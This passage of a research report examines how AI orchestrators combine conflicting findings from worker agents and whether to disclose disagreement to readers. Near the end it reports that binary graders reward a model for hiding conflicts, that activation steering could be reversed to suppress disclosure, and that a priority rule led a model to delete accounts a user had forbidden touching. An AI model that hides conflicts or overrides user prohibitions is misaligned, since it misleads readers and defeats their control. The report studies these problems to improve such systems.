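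Factual questions are closer to what research workers do. AgentAuditor raised accuracy from 29.8% to 34.2% on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 59.9% to 63.4% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. It could not fix most of the cases where voting failed, because none of the three workers had the correct answer in 83.1% of those cases on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. A system that only chooses between $412 million and $437 million will likewise fail if both figures are wrong.

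### Letting the workers debate

Debate often improves on a single model, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that majority voting without any discussion accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy across seven tests from 72.1% to 76.9%.

Batra and colleagues compared debate with a vote and with a control in which models reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds. They tested three small models, using three copies of the same model in each debate. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models. For the third, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. But with debate, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often than in the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 points.

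The discussion mostly confirmed the initial vote. When a group first split 2 to 1 and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The agents' written reasons did not always cause them to change their answers. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3.5-9B right after it read the other agents' answers, it already gave its eventual new answer in 65.4% of the cases where it later switched, compared with 22.3% when it had no other answers to read.

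Longer debates made the agents even less independent. On questions they initially disagreed about, three debaters counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. The formula for effective voters gives a correlation above 0.9 for those debates. An orchestrator that receives three matching reports after such a debate has hardly more evidence than one report would provide.

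Debate may be more useful when the participants know different things. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged one round of feedback on questions about cultural norms. Individual models became more accurate in 19 of 21 settings, but adding a final judge improved on their accuracy in only 11. The tasks and models differ from those in the other studies, so this is only weak evidence that the variety of models made the difference.

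Workers who have read different documents also know different things. For CorpX, a short exchange could settle the disagreement if worker B mentions that the lenders' presentation calls its figure a forecast. A system could save each worker's answer before asking the workers to exchange sources and quotations, so that the original disagreement isn't lost.

### Going back to the source or running a test

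All the rules so far are ways to choose among findings the workers have already reported. The orchestrator can instead look for new evidence by reopening a document, repeating a calculation or running code.

In the formula for weighted votes, a check that is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question has a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, about three and a half times the weight of a worker that is right 70% of the time. Suppose three such workers split 2 to 1 and the check supports the minority. If the check's errors are independent of the workers', the minority answer is about 89% likely to be right.

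The check has to bring in new information. In the mathematics test by Yang, Li and colleagues, a model that solved the problem again from the start did worse than voting when the majority was right, and when the minority was right, it found the correct answer only about a third of the time. It had the same information as the workers and could repeat their mistakes. Opening the annual report at the cited page, by contrast, shows whether the page contains $412 million. A fresh worker given only the document and the question could do this without being influenced by the earlier votes.

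Looking up sources need not take much work if the system has already matched the workers' claims by subject. In the earlier example, the detector compared 100 matched pairs and flagged 11, of which 9 were real conflicts. Looking up the sources for those 11 pairs takes much less work than having several workers repeat the whole task.

Reopening a source can settle only some conflicts, however. It reveals the error if worker B misread $412 million in the presentation as $437 million. But if the two documents really give different figures, reopening them only confirms that the workers read them correctly, and the system needs a reason to prefer one document, such as a later date, a note that a figure is provisional, or a correction from the company. Sometimes the system can't reach the source, for instance because a website blocks automated visitors.

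Tests have similar limits. Running a program can settle a disagreement between two workers about whether it crashes on a certain input, but not one about which of two designs a user would prefer. A passing test is also weak evidence about cases it does not cover.

### When a system can decide alone

A system has good grounds to settle a conflict without asking anyone if four conditions hold:

1. The question has one right answer, and both claims refer to the same period, definition and unit.
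2. The orchestrator has both claims and knows where each came from.
3. A source, calculation or test decides between them. Failing that, the developer has measured how often the chosen rule is right on similar conflicts.
4. A wrong choice would do little harm or would be easy to reverse.

A vote alone can settle a minor factual question if the workers used different models and sources and the margin is wide. A 2-to-1 split among copies of one model is not enough, because the majority may be no more reliable than a single worker.

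The CorpX conflict meets the first three conditions if the definitions match and the orchestrator has information showing that the $437 million was only a forecast. The fourth condition is harder to meet because the buyer may base an offer for the whole company on this figure.

A system that has settled a conflict can still disclose it in one sentence. For example, its report could state that revenue was $412 million and add that a November presentation had forecast $437 million.

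Disclosure is useful because every rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. Nine of the 48 reversals by Minority Sentinel were wrong, even though its designers had made it cautious. Yang, Li and colleagues warn that a structured audit can look more reliable than a simple vote and lead users to trust the result too much. If the report gives the rejected figure and the reason for rejecting it, readers can judge that reason instead of trusting the result because the process looks thorough.

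## When is it better to show the disagreement than to give one answer?

Suppose the orchestrator has both revenue figures for CorpX and, after rechecking the documents, considers $412 million more likely but isn't sure. It can report only that figure, report it and mention the $437 million, or leave the question open. There are four main arguments for telling the reader about the conflict: the reader may know something that settles it, the disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong, stating one figure confidently encourages too much trust, and nobody can check or resolve a conflict they don't know about.

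Researchers have tested parts of this case by giving people conflicting advice, mostly from AI systems, but no experiment used a report that an orchestrator had written from its workers' findings. Most used short questions with two possible answers, so they show how people react to conflicting advice but not how often a buyer would catch a wrong figure in a long report.

### Readers who can settle the conflict

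The buyer's accountant may know that CorpX sold a subsidiary in December, which would explain why an earlier presentation gives a higher figure. If no document mentions the sale, the orchestrator can't consider it. The accountant has no reason to mention the sale if the report gives only one figure.

The best evidence that readers can contribute in this way comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On one type of question, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw the two AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better one 77.6%.

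An observer used recordings to work out why the teams chose their answers. In 307 cases, a team changed its answer without simply adopting one that both AIs gave. Choices based on the players' own knowledge were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those based on an AI's explanation and 54.5% for those based on an AI's confidence score. The last figure covers only about 11 choices, and the analysis includes only cases where at least one of the available answers was right. Players may also have used their own knowledge mainly on easier questions.

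What readers think they know can also mislead them. When a team's first answer was wrong and two AIs disagreed, one supporting that answer and the other giving the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A buyer who already believes that revenue was $437 million might treat the lenders' presentation as confirmation and ignore the annual report.

### Disagreement as a warning

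In theory, a unanimous answer from independent workers is far more reliable than a 2-to-1 majority. Agreement between real models can also be informative, but how much depends on the material. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3 diagnosed medical cases, and when they agreed, they were right in 91.3% of cases in one dataset and 77.6% in another. The paper recommends sending cases where the models disagree to an expert.

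A warning is useful only if readers act on it, and participants in one experiment did not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each price three times, once from the car's photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half also saw the two separate ones. Some participants in each half also received written explanations. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate ones agreed.

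| Separate verdicts | What participants did | Saw only the combined verdict | Saw all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed a correct combined verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Rejected a wrong combined verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed a correct combined verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected a wrong combined verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the combined verdict more often when they were shown that the separate verdicts agreed, even when that verdict was wrong, but showing them a disagreement had almost no effect.

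The study's design limits what it shows about disagreement. The combined verdict was equally reliable in both groups, so participants couldn't use a disagreement to judge whether the verdict was wrong. They also got no feedback from which to learn what a disagreement meant. People might respond differently if disagreement did predict errors. The set-up also differs from an orchestrator with workers, because GPT-5.1 re-examined the photographs and specifications to reach its combined verdict instead of merging two reports.

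The result for agreement is more worrying, because participants treated it as confirmation even though both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A line such as "three workers confirmed this figure" could mislead readers of a report on CorpX in the same way. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

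Readers may not work that out for themselves. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing people several responses from a model had no significant effect on how they saw the system. Some participants checked the responses against one another, but participants did not always see differences between them as a bad sign.

### Misplaced trust in a single answer

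People often follow a single adviser even when their own first answer was right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

After hearing both sides, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before the session. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in 49.3% of sessions. The advantage of hearing both sides was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

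An orchestrator should be right more often than an adviser with an assigned position, which makes a single answer look better than it does in this experiment. According to the results from Rahman and colleagues, people ended up right in about 83.9% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37.4% of those with a wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability q, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

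83.9% × q + 37.4% × (1 − q)

This equals the 70.1% from the debates when q is about 70%. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time, people would be right 74.6% of the time, more often than after hearing both sides. The estimate is rough because people might trust a better adviser more. It suggests that giving both sides equal room makes most sense when the orchestrator has little idea which is right.

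A contradiction can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if it contradicted itself. The contradictions arose naturally, in only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

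In other experiments, people saw a dissenting opinion alongside the main advice. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. People followed the model's mistakes significantly less often when they also saw a second model's opposing prediction and explanation, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

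Dissent can also lead people away from good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15 of 20. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, a second opinion generally made them less likely to accept the model's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly in the first experiment, and it fell in two of the four versions tested in the second. Whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or another AI made no significant difference.

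Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar trade-off with 348 participants. In their main study, people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date, with help from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. People decided more accurately with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, but they did not do significantly better with five than with one on any task.

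On the income task with three advisers, people who had started with the right answer kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time if one adviser dissented, but only 21% if all three agreed. People who had started with the wrong answer switched to a correct majority 46% of the time if one adviser dissented, compared with 90% if all three agreed. With five advisers, people still became more accurate after a 4-to-1 split. After a 3-to-2 split they did not, and their confidence fell significantly on two of the three tasks. The splits arose naturally, so the divided cases may also have been harder.

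### Keeping the conflict on record

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient can then do little to check the conclusions and has to rely on the sender. Organisations can't avoid this entirely, because nobody can read everything. A system with subagents absorbs uncertainty at least twice, when a subagent summarises its documents and again when the orchestrator writes the final answer.

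US intelligence agencies reduce the problem by recording dissents in their joint estimates. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence for this was not compelling. It also agreed with Energy Department experts that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The public version said that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but did not name the agencies that held this view.

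In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The dissents did not prevent the mistake, but they let investigators see who had objected and why. Readers of the public version knew that experts disagreed about the tubes, but could not tell that the dissenters included the government's uranium enrichment specialists.

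An orchestrator could keep a similar record in a log without showing it to the reader. That would be enough for an audit if someone had a reason to open the log and it still existed. Claude Code keeps logs for 30 days by default, which could be too short, because the buyer might not discover a problem with CorpX's revenue until months after the purchase. A sentence about the disagreement in the report would last as long as the report.

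### When a flag is worth the reader's time

A simple rule is to show a conflict when the expected loss from a wrong choice exceeds the cost of the reader's attention:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the system has chosen the wrong claim, L is the loss if it has, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose p is 20%, L is $10,000, and c is $200 of the reader's time. The expected loss is 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000, ten times the cost of checking, so the system should show the conflict. A 20% chance of error is realistic, since the minority was right in about a quarter of the split debates in the Minority Sentinel experiment.

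The result can change if the detector also raises false alarms. If there are k false flags for every real conflict, and the reader checks them all, the rule becomes

p × L > c × (1 + k)

| False flags per real conflict | Total cost of checking | Expected loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $2,000 | Show the flags |
| 4 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Show the flags |
| 9 | $2,000 | $2,000 | No difference |
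| 14 | $3,000 | $2,000 | Leave them out |

With these numbers, flags are no longer worthwhile once there are more than nine false ones for each real conflict. In the earlier example, the detector that compared all 4,000 pairs of claims raised about ten false flags per real conflict, just over the limit. Matching the claims by subject first reduced this to about one false flag for every four or five real conflicts.

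The stakes matter just as much. If an error in CorpX's revenue could cost the buyer $1 million, the flags would be worth checking even if there were several hundred false ones for each real conflict, as long as the buyer kept checking them. If an error in a minor detail could cost $500, the expected loss is $100, so a $200 check would not be worthwhile even if every flag were accurate.

The rule also assumes that a reader who checks always finds the right answer. If a flag leads the reader to correct a wrong choice with probability g, and to abandon a right one with probability h, the rule becomes

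[p × g − (1 − p) × h] × L > c × (1 + k)

In the study by Kim and colleagues, people were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. If a flag had the same effect, g would be 13.6%, and the expected benefit would fall from $2,000 to $272. That would still justify a $200 check if there were few false flags. But if the flag also led readers to abandon a right answer 2% of the time, the benefit would fall to $112, which is less than the check costs.

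This calculation uses a number from a very different task, but it shows why the reader's ability to resolve the conflict matters so much. A flag that points to the right page of the annual report should have a much higher g than one that only marks the disagreement.

### The case for giving one answer

People delegate a task because they want an answer. A reader who has to choose between two figures repeats part of the work, often with less information than the orchestrator had. In the car-price experiment, participants rejected the system's advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of the rejected advice was correct. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been right 75% of the time, but average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. Refusing to answer can have drawbacks too, as the tests of StateFuse's cautious resolver showed.

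This is a good argument against leaving every conflict open, but a system can still give a definite answer and mention the conflict beside it. Readers who want only the answer spend a few extra seconds reading. The system could also hide the details until someone asks for them. When participants in *Does More Advice Help?* could request a second opinion instead of always seeing one, they accepted fewer of the model's mistakes in some cases without rejecting more of its correct answers.

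Readers may also start to ignore flags that appear too often, and after many false alarms they may dismiss one that concerns a real error. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), on AI advice for doctors, argues that a system should offer a recommendation only when it is sufficiently confident, because doctors have to verify each one. Even a small effort can put people off. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the sources offered to them.

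Showing fewer flags should help keep readers from losing interest in them. A developer can use the decision rule to set a threshold for showing flags, then record how often readers open a flag and how often it leads to a correction. If readers stop opening flags, the threshold is probably too low. These experiments can't show how quickly readers would lose interest, because none of them followed people for weeks.

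Trivial conflicts can hide serious ones even in a single report. If a list of twelve conflicts includes a misspelt name, a rounding difference and the $25 million gap in revenue, the reader has to find the one that matters. Conflicting advice also takes time to process. In *Does More Advice Help?*, people took longer to decide when the second opinion often disagreed with the model.

To sort conflicts this way, the orchestrator can work out the conclusion using each claim in turn. A conflict that doesn't change the recommendation can go in an appendix, but one that changes the offer for CorpX by millions belongs next to the offer. The orchestrator may misjudge which conflicts matter, so keeping the full list in an appendix is safer than deleting it.

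Presenting two claims as equals can also make the weaker one look credible. If a report puts CorpX's audited revenue beside a figure from an anonymous blog and says only that "sources differ", the reader may think the question is open. Seeing more options doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right, but also 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

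Both claims can also be wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that comparing the AI's suggestion with an alternative did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. The paper's explanation is that when the suggestion was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so people chose the better of two bad options.

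An orchestrator can avoid giving both claims equal weight by describing the sources and stating which claim it prefers, but this can mislead readers when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement together with its confidence or evidence did significantly worse at checking answers than people without AI help. The decline was not significant for people who saw the evidence without a judgement, or the judgement alone. An orchestrator should therefore state a preference if it has good grounds for one, but if its grounds are weak, it may do better to describe the evidence and let the reader decide.

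### How to display a conflict

To act on a conflict, a reader needs to know what each claim is, where it comes from, how it affects the conclusion and what would settle it. Suppose the lenders' presentation is undated and does not say whether its figure is a forecast. The report could put this note beside the revenue figure:

| Part of the note | Text |
|---|---|
| Figure used in this report | $412 million, from the audited annual report of March 2026 |
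| Conflicting figure | $437 million, from page 9 of an undated presentation to lenders |
| Effect on the conclusion | At twice annual revenue, the higher figure would raise the offer by $50 million |
| What would settle it | CorpX's finance team can confirm whether the presentation used a forecast |

The row on the effect helps the reader decide whether to spend time on the conflict, and the last row gives a quicker way to resolve it than rereading both documents.

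Several of the experiments support parts of this design. Reingold and colleagues found that people followed the first model's mistakes less often when they saw a second model's opposing prediction than when they saw only the first model's evidence for and against. This suggests that a report should present the $437 million as a separate claim with its own source, rather than as a caveat such as "revenue may be somewhat higher". Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers.

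Links to sources help too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open the links. Because many readers won't open them, the note itself should state the most important facts about each source, such as whether the figure is audited.

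A report can show a conflict only after the work is finished. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), this is also when most current systems ask for the user's approval. That may be too late if workers have already spent hours on calculations that use a disputed figure.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that shows conflicts while the agents are still working. In its example, a user plans a trip to San Francisco. The orchestrator turns the request into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary, which the user can edit, and assigns them to workers. A verifier then checks the results against the user's requirements.

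If a traveller's outbound flight clashes with an evening show, for example, OrchVis flags both goals. The user can open a panel that shows which workers' results conflict and offers possible repairs, with the predicted progress, risk and cost of each. The orchestrator pauses only the affected parts of the plan. If the user rejects the repairs, OrchVis generates new ones.

The verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and also gives it a satisfaction score:

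S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

Hard constraints are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. The score alone can hide a conflict. If λ is 0.25, a plan that meets three of four requirements and every preference scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the same as a plan that meets all four requirements and none of the preferences. The separate report on whether the goal has been achieved is therefore essential.

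OrchVis handles conflicts between plans, not between factual claims. For CorpX, the verifier would need a rule that two figures for the same year and definition must match, and the workers would have to report both figures. The system could then pause the margin calculations, show the buyer both sources and offer to ask CorpX for clarification, while other workers continued to review the company's contracts. Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users, so it is unknown whether the display helps people make better decisions.

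## Can instructions or training make an orchestrator report disagreement?

A developer can try to make an orchestrator report conflicting findings, such as the $437 million, by asking for this in the instructions, altering the model's activations while it writes, or training it with rewards for disclosing them. The evidence on all three methods comes from single models that were given the conflicting documents directly. Zhang and colleagues did not test reporting instructions in their legal study and left that to later work.

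Their results do show the most that instructions to the orchestrator alone could achieve. If the orchestrator had flagged every conflict it received under required delegation, the detection rate would have risen from 13.2% to 24.4%. Instructions that made workers pass on every pair they had read would have raised that maximum to 68.7%.

### Asking for balance

Liu and colleagues tested instructions on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Each model received web pages that disagreed and wrote a three-paragraph report. The plain instruction did not mention conflict. In a second version, the researchers told the model to hedge and acknowledge potential conflicts. In the strongest version, they also told it to attribute statements to documents and to avoid definite claims unless several documents agreed.

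The table shows the average share of claims in a report that some documents supported and others contradicted.

| Model | Plain | Balanced | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The changes are small enough that some could be due to chance, and the strongest wording made Qwen3-32B's score worse. But this score, ConflictScore-Count, is a poor measure of disclosure. Suppose a report on CorpX makes three undisputed claims and can treat revenue in one of four ways:

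| Treatment of revenue | Conflicted claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only $412 million | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Gives both figures, scored as one claim | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Gives both figures, scored as two claims | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Leaves revenue out | 0 of 3 | 0 |

A report that discloses a disagreement can therefore get the best score or the worst, and a report that avoids the subject also gets the best score. Qwen3-32B's higher score could even mean that it disclosed more, because the strongest instruction asked for phrases such as "According to one article", which tend to produce separate claims. The same instruction set the goal of "minimizing factual conflicts", which a model could meet by leaving out contested points. To find out whether the instructions worked, someone would have to count how many of the 900 reports mention a disagreement.

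Liu and colleagues got better results by telling a model which of its claims was in conflict. Four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using pages from a web search. When a conflict detector found a problem, the model received the disputed claim and the evidence against it, then answered again. Accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a general instruction to watch for contradictions. On the questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 2% to 4% of the right ones wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the specific feedback, because models given the general instruction didn't get a second attempt. Since the models only chose between two options, the test measured their accuracy but not whether they would report a conflict.

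### Asking for the contradictions themselves

Direct instructions to report contradictions have a clearer effect, as the WikiContradict experiment showed, but they still often fail. Assefa and Cho found a similar pattern with Qwen 0.8B, a very small model. When told to resolve any conflict with known facts, it disclosed the disagreement between its two documents in 10.9% of answers. When told to point out any mismatch between the documents, it did so in 35.3%, and in 22.4% it also declined to pick a side. Another 12% of answers were cut off before they finished and counted as failures. Without them, the disclosure rate would be about 40%.

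Instructions about format can make a model less likely to report a contradiction. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on long texts with contradictory facts hidden in them, using a prompt that told the models to answer with only a person's full name. On texts of about 1,000 words, almost every answer gave one name without mentioning the alternative. Without the restriction, models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

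An instruction can also require a model to look for contradictions without requiring it to report them. *MAVEN* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent merging several drafts to identify any contradictions, then "state them objectively, or choose the side with stronger evidence". An orchestrator could follow this prompt perfectly and still choose one side without reporting the contradiction.

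Rules about which source takes priority can have a similar effect. Pandey added a rule that a developer's written procedure takes absolute precedence over the user's stored preferences. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user about the conflict in 31 of 155 runs without the rule and 11 of 156 with it. But among the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's runs that contained text, the share that named the conflict or justified the choice rose from 25% to 39% with the rule.

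The rule also affected decisions a developer might not have had in mind. In some scenarios, the procedure required an action the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts. GPT-OSS-20B took that action in 28% of these runs without the rule and 90% with it. A developer who tells an orchestrator to prefer audited figures should therefore add a separate instruction to mention any figure it rejects.

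A developer could also use two requests, the first asking the orchestrator to list the conflicts in its workers' reports and the second requiring the final answer to address each one. The models Lee and colleagues tested nearly always recognised a conflict when asked about it directly, but often left it out of ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues did not test this procedure, and a model asked to list conflicts may report some that don't exist.

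### Steering the model's activations

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the tendency to favour earlier sources by changing the model's activations directly. The method, a form of activation steering, works as follows:

1. The model reads each source alone, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. They average these to get a neutral centre, μ.
2. The model reads all the sources together, which gives the combined activations, c.
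3. The researchers repeat this for a fifth of the examples and average the results. The direction from the average c to the average μ is the correction.
4. While the model answers new questions, they add a small step in that direction to its activations.

In symbols, with bars for averages over the examples, the direction and the correction are

u = (μ̄ − c̄) / ‖μ̄ − c̄‖, h ← h + αu

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, and α is the step size, which was 1. The method needs no correct answers and no further training. The table shows the results when the researchers applied the correction at every token.

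| Type of conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Steered | GPT-OSS-20B | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential (% correct) | 24.8 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 45.7 |
| Misinformation (% correct) | 27.5 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 56.0 |
| Temporal (% correct) | 19.5 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Ambiguity (unevenness) | 41.5 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| Granularity (unevenness) | 34.4 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Perspective (unevenness) | 36.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 32.0 |

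Eleven of the 12 results improved, and the weaker model gained most, but on the three types with correct answers, the share of statements grounded in the sources fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. A different correction, which makes a model rely more on supplied text in general, raised Llama's temporal score to 34.7%. Much of that gain may therefore come from relying more on the sources rather than treating them more evenly. Neither accuracy nor evenness measures whether an answer mentioned the conflict.

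Assefa and Cho steered Qwen 0.8B towards disclosure itself. They tested it on 109 questions where it had ignored an instruction to report the disagreement. A push towards disclosure made it report the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second push, against settling on one answer, raised the total to 46. They tested only these failures, so they did not measure how often the pushes would make the model report a conflict when the documents agree. They also warn that someone could reverse the method to suppress disclosure.

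Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a developer can use them only with models whose weights are available. If the orchestrator is a GPT or Claude model that its maker hosts, only the maker could steer it this way. Yang and colleagues tested models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to much larger ones.

### Why a grader can reward silence

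Training may discourage an orchestrator from reporting disagreement. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives one point for the correct figure and nothing for any other answer, leaving the question open always scores zero, while a guess has some chance of scoring a point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made this argument about uncertainty in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most of the popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess. They proposed telling the model how confident it should be before answering and taking away points for mistakes. With a required confidence of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0.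 An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth giving only if

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

Suppose an orchestrator gives $412 million a 60% chance of being right and $437 million a 40% chance. The table shows its expected score under three graders. The second requires 75% confidence, so it deducts 3 points for a mistake. The third gives half a point for disclosing the conflict.

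| Answer | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | Mistakes cost 3 points | Extra 0.5 for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $412 million, no mention of the conflict | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| $412 million, with the conflicting figure | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Both figures, question left open | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first grader gives no points for mentioning the other figure, and could deduct points if it expects a single number. Penalising mistakes makes it better to leave the question open, but an orchestrator that commits to a figure still has no reason to mention the other one unless the grader separately rewards disclosure.

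Such a reward needs its own penalty, or the model will learn to report conflicts everywhere. If a genuine conflict earns b points and a false one costs f, and a suspected conflict has a probability q of being genuine, reporting it is worthwhile when

q × b > (1 − q) × f

If b and f are both half a point, the orchestrator should report conflicts that are more likely than not to be genuine. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can raise f.

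The same problem affects models that state probabilities. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on the likelier option. If $412 million is 60% likely to be correct and the alternative 40%, a model that chooses $412 million with probability x has an expected reward of 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which keeps rising until x reaches 1. *SanSi* subtracts the stated probability from the reward, so that higher confidence lowers the reward. In this example, training then minimises a penalty of (x − 0.6)², which is lowest when x is 0.6. An orchestrator trained this way would at least have a realistic estimate of the odds to report.

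### Rewarding the use of evidence

A grader can also score how an answer handles its sources. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed a check of the final answer. In 32 (12.5%), the answer did not acknowledge that the retrieved sources conflicted. Another 85 cited several supporting pages that were not independent of each other.

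Their grader asks up to six questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does a central claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents have independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute each side to its source? (If the sources agree, the grader checks whether the answer overstates or understates their agreement.)
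6. Does it weigh the sources' authority, dates and consistency properly?

An answer's label is the number of the question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is the label minus 1, divided by 6, so an answer that misses a conflict still gets half the maximum reward, and one that acknowledges the conflict without saying which source supports which side gets two thirds.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this reward alone, with no points for a correct answer. On 512 questions with fixed sets of documents, a separate judge model gave it an average label of 2.83 before training and 4.19 afterwards.

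Most of the improvement came from better citations. Failures at the first question fell from 186 to 20, so many more answers reached the question about conflicts. Of the answers that got that far, 63 of 161 (39%) missed a conflict before training and 110 of 316 (35%) did afterwards. These percentages are not the shares of conflicts missed, because some of the documents agreed with one another, and the comparison is limited because the two groups contain different questions. Still, there is little sign that the model became much better at reporting conflicts. The researchers could test a larger reward for that step, or train on more examples that reach it.

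### Training the orchestrator

Training an orchestrator also requires determining which of its decisions deserve credit for a good result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this research up to May 2026 and divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a worker, which worker to use, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop.

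Zhang describes two methods for combining results. M-GRPO trains a main agent that works from its subagents' summaries. Context-Folding treats combining as an action and gives each branch roughly the reward of the whole task, adjusted by up to 0.2 depending on whether the branch kept to its assignment. Both rely on a language model's summaries, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the 84 works the survey collected explicitly models how uncertain the workers' claims are. The survey also found no method that trains the decision to stop. An orchestrator with two conflicting revenue figures faces that decision when it has to either start another check or write its report.

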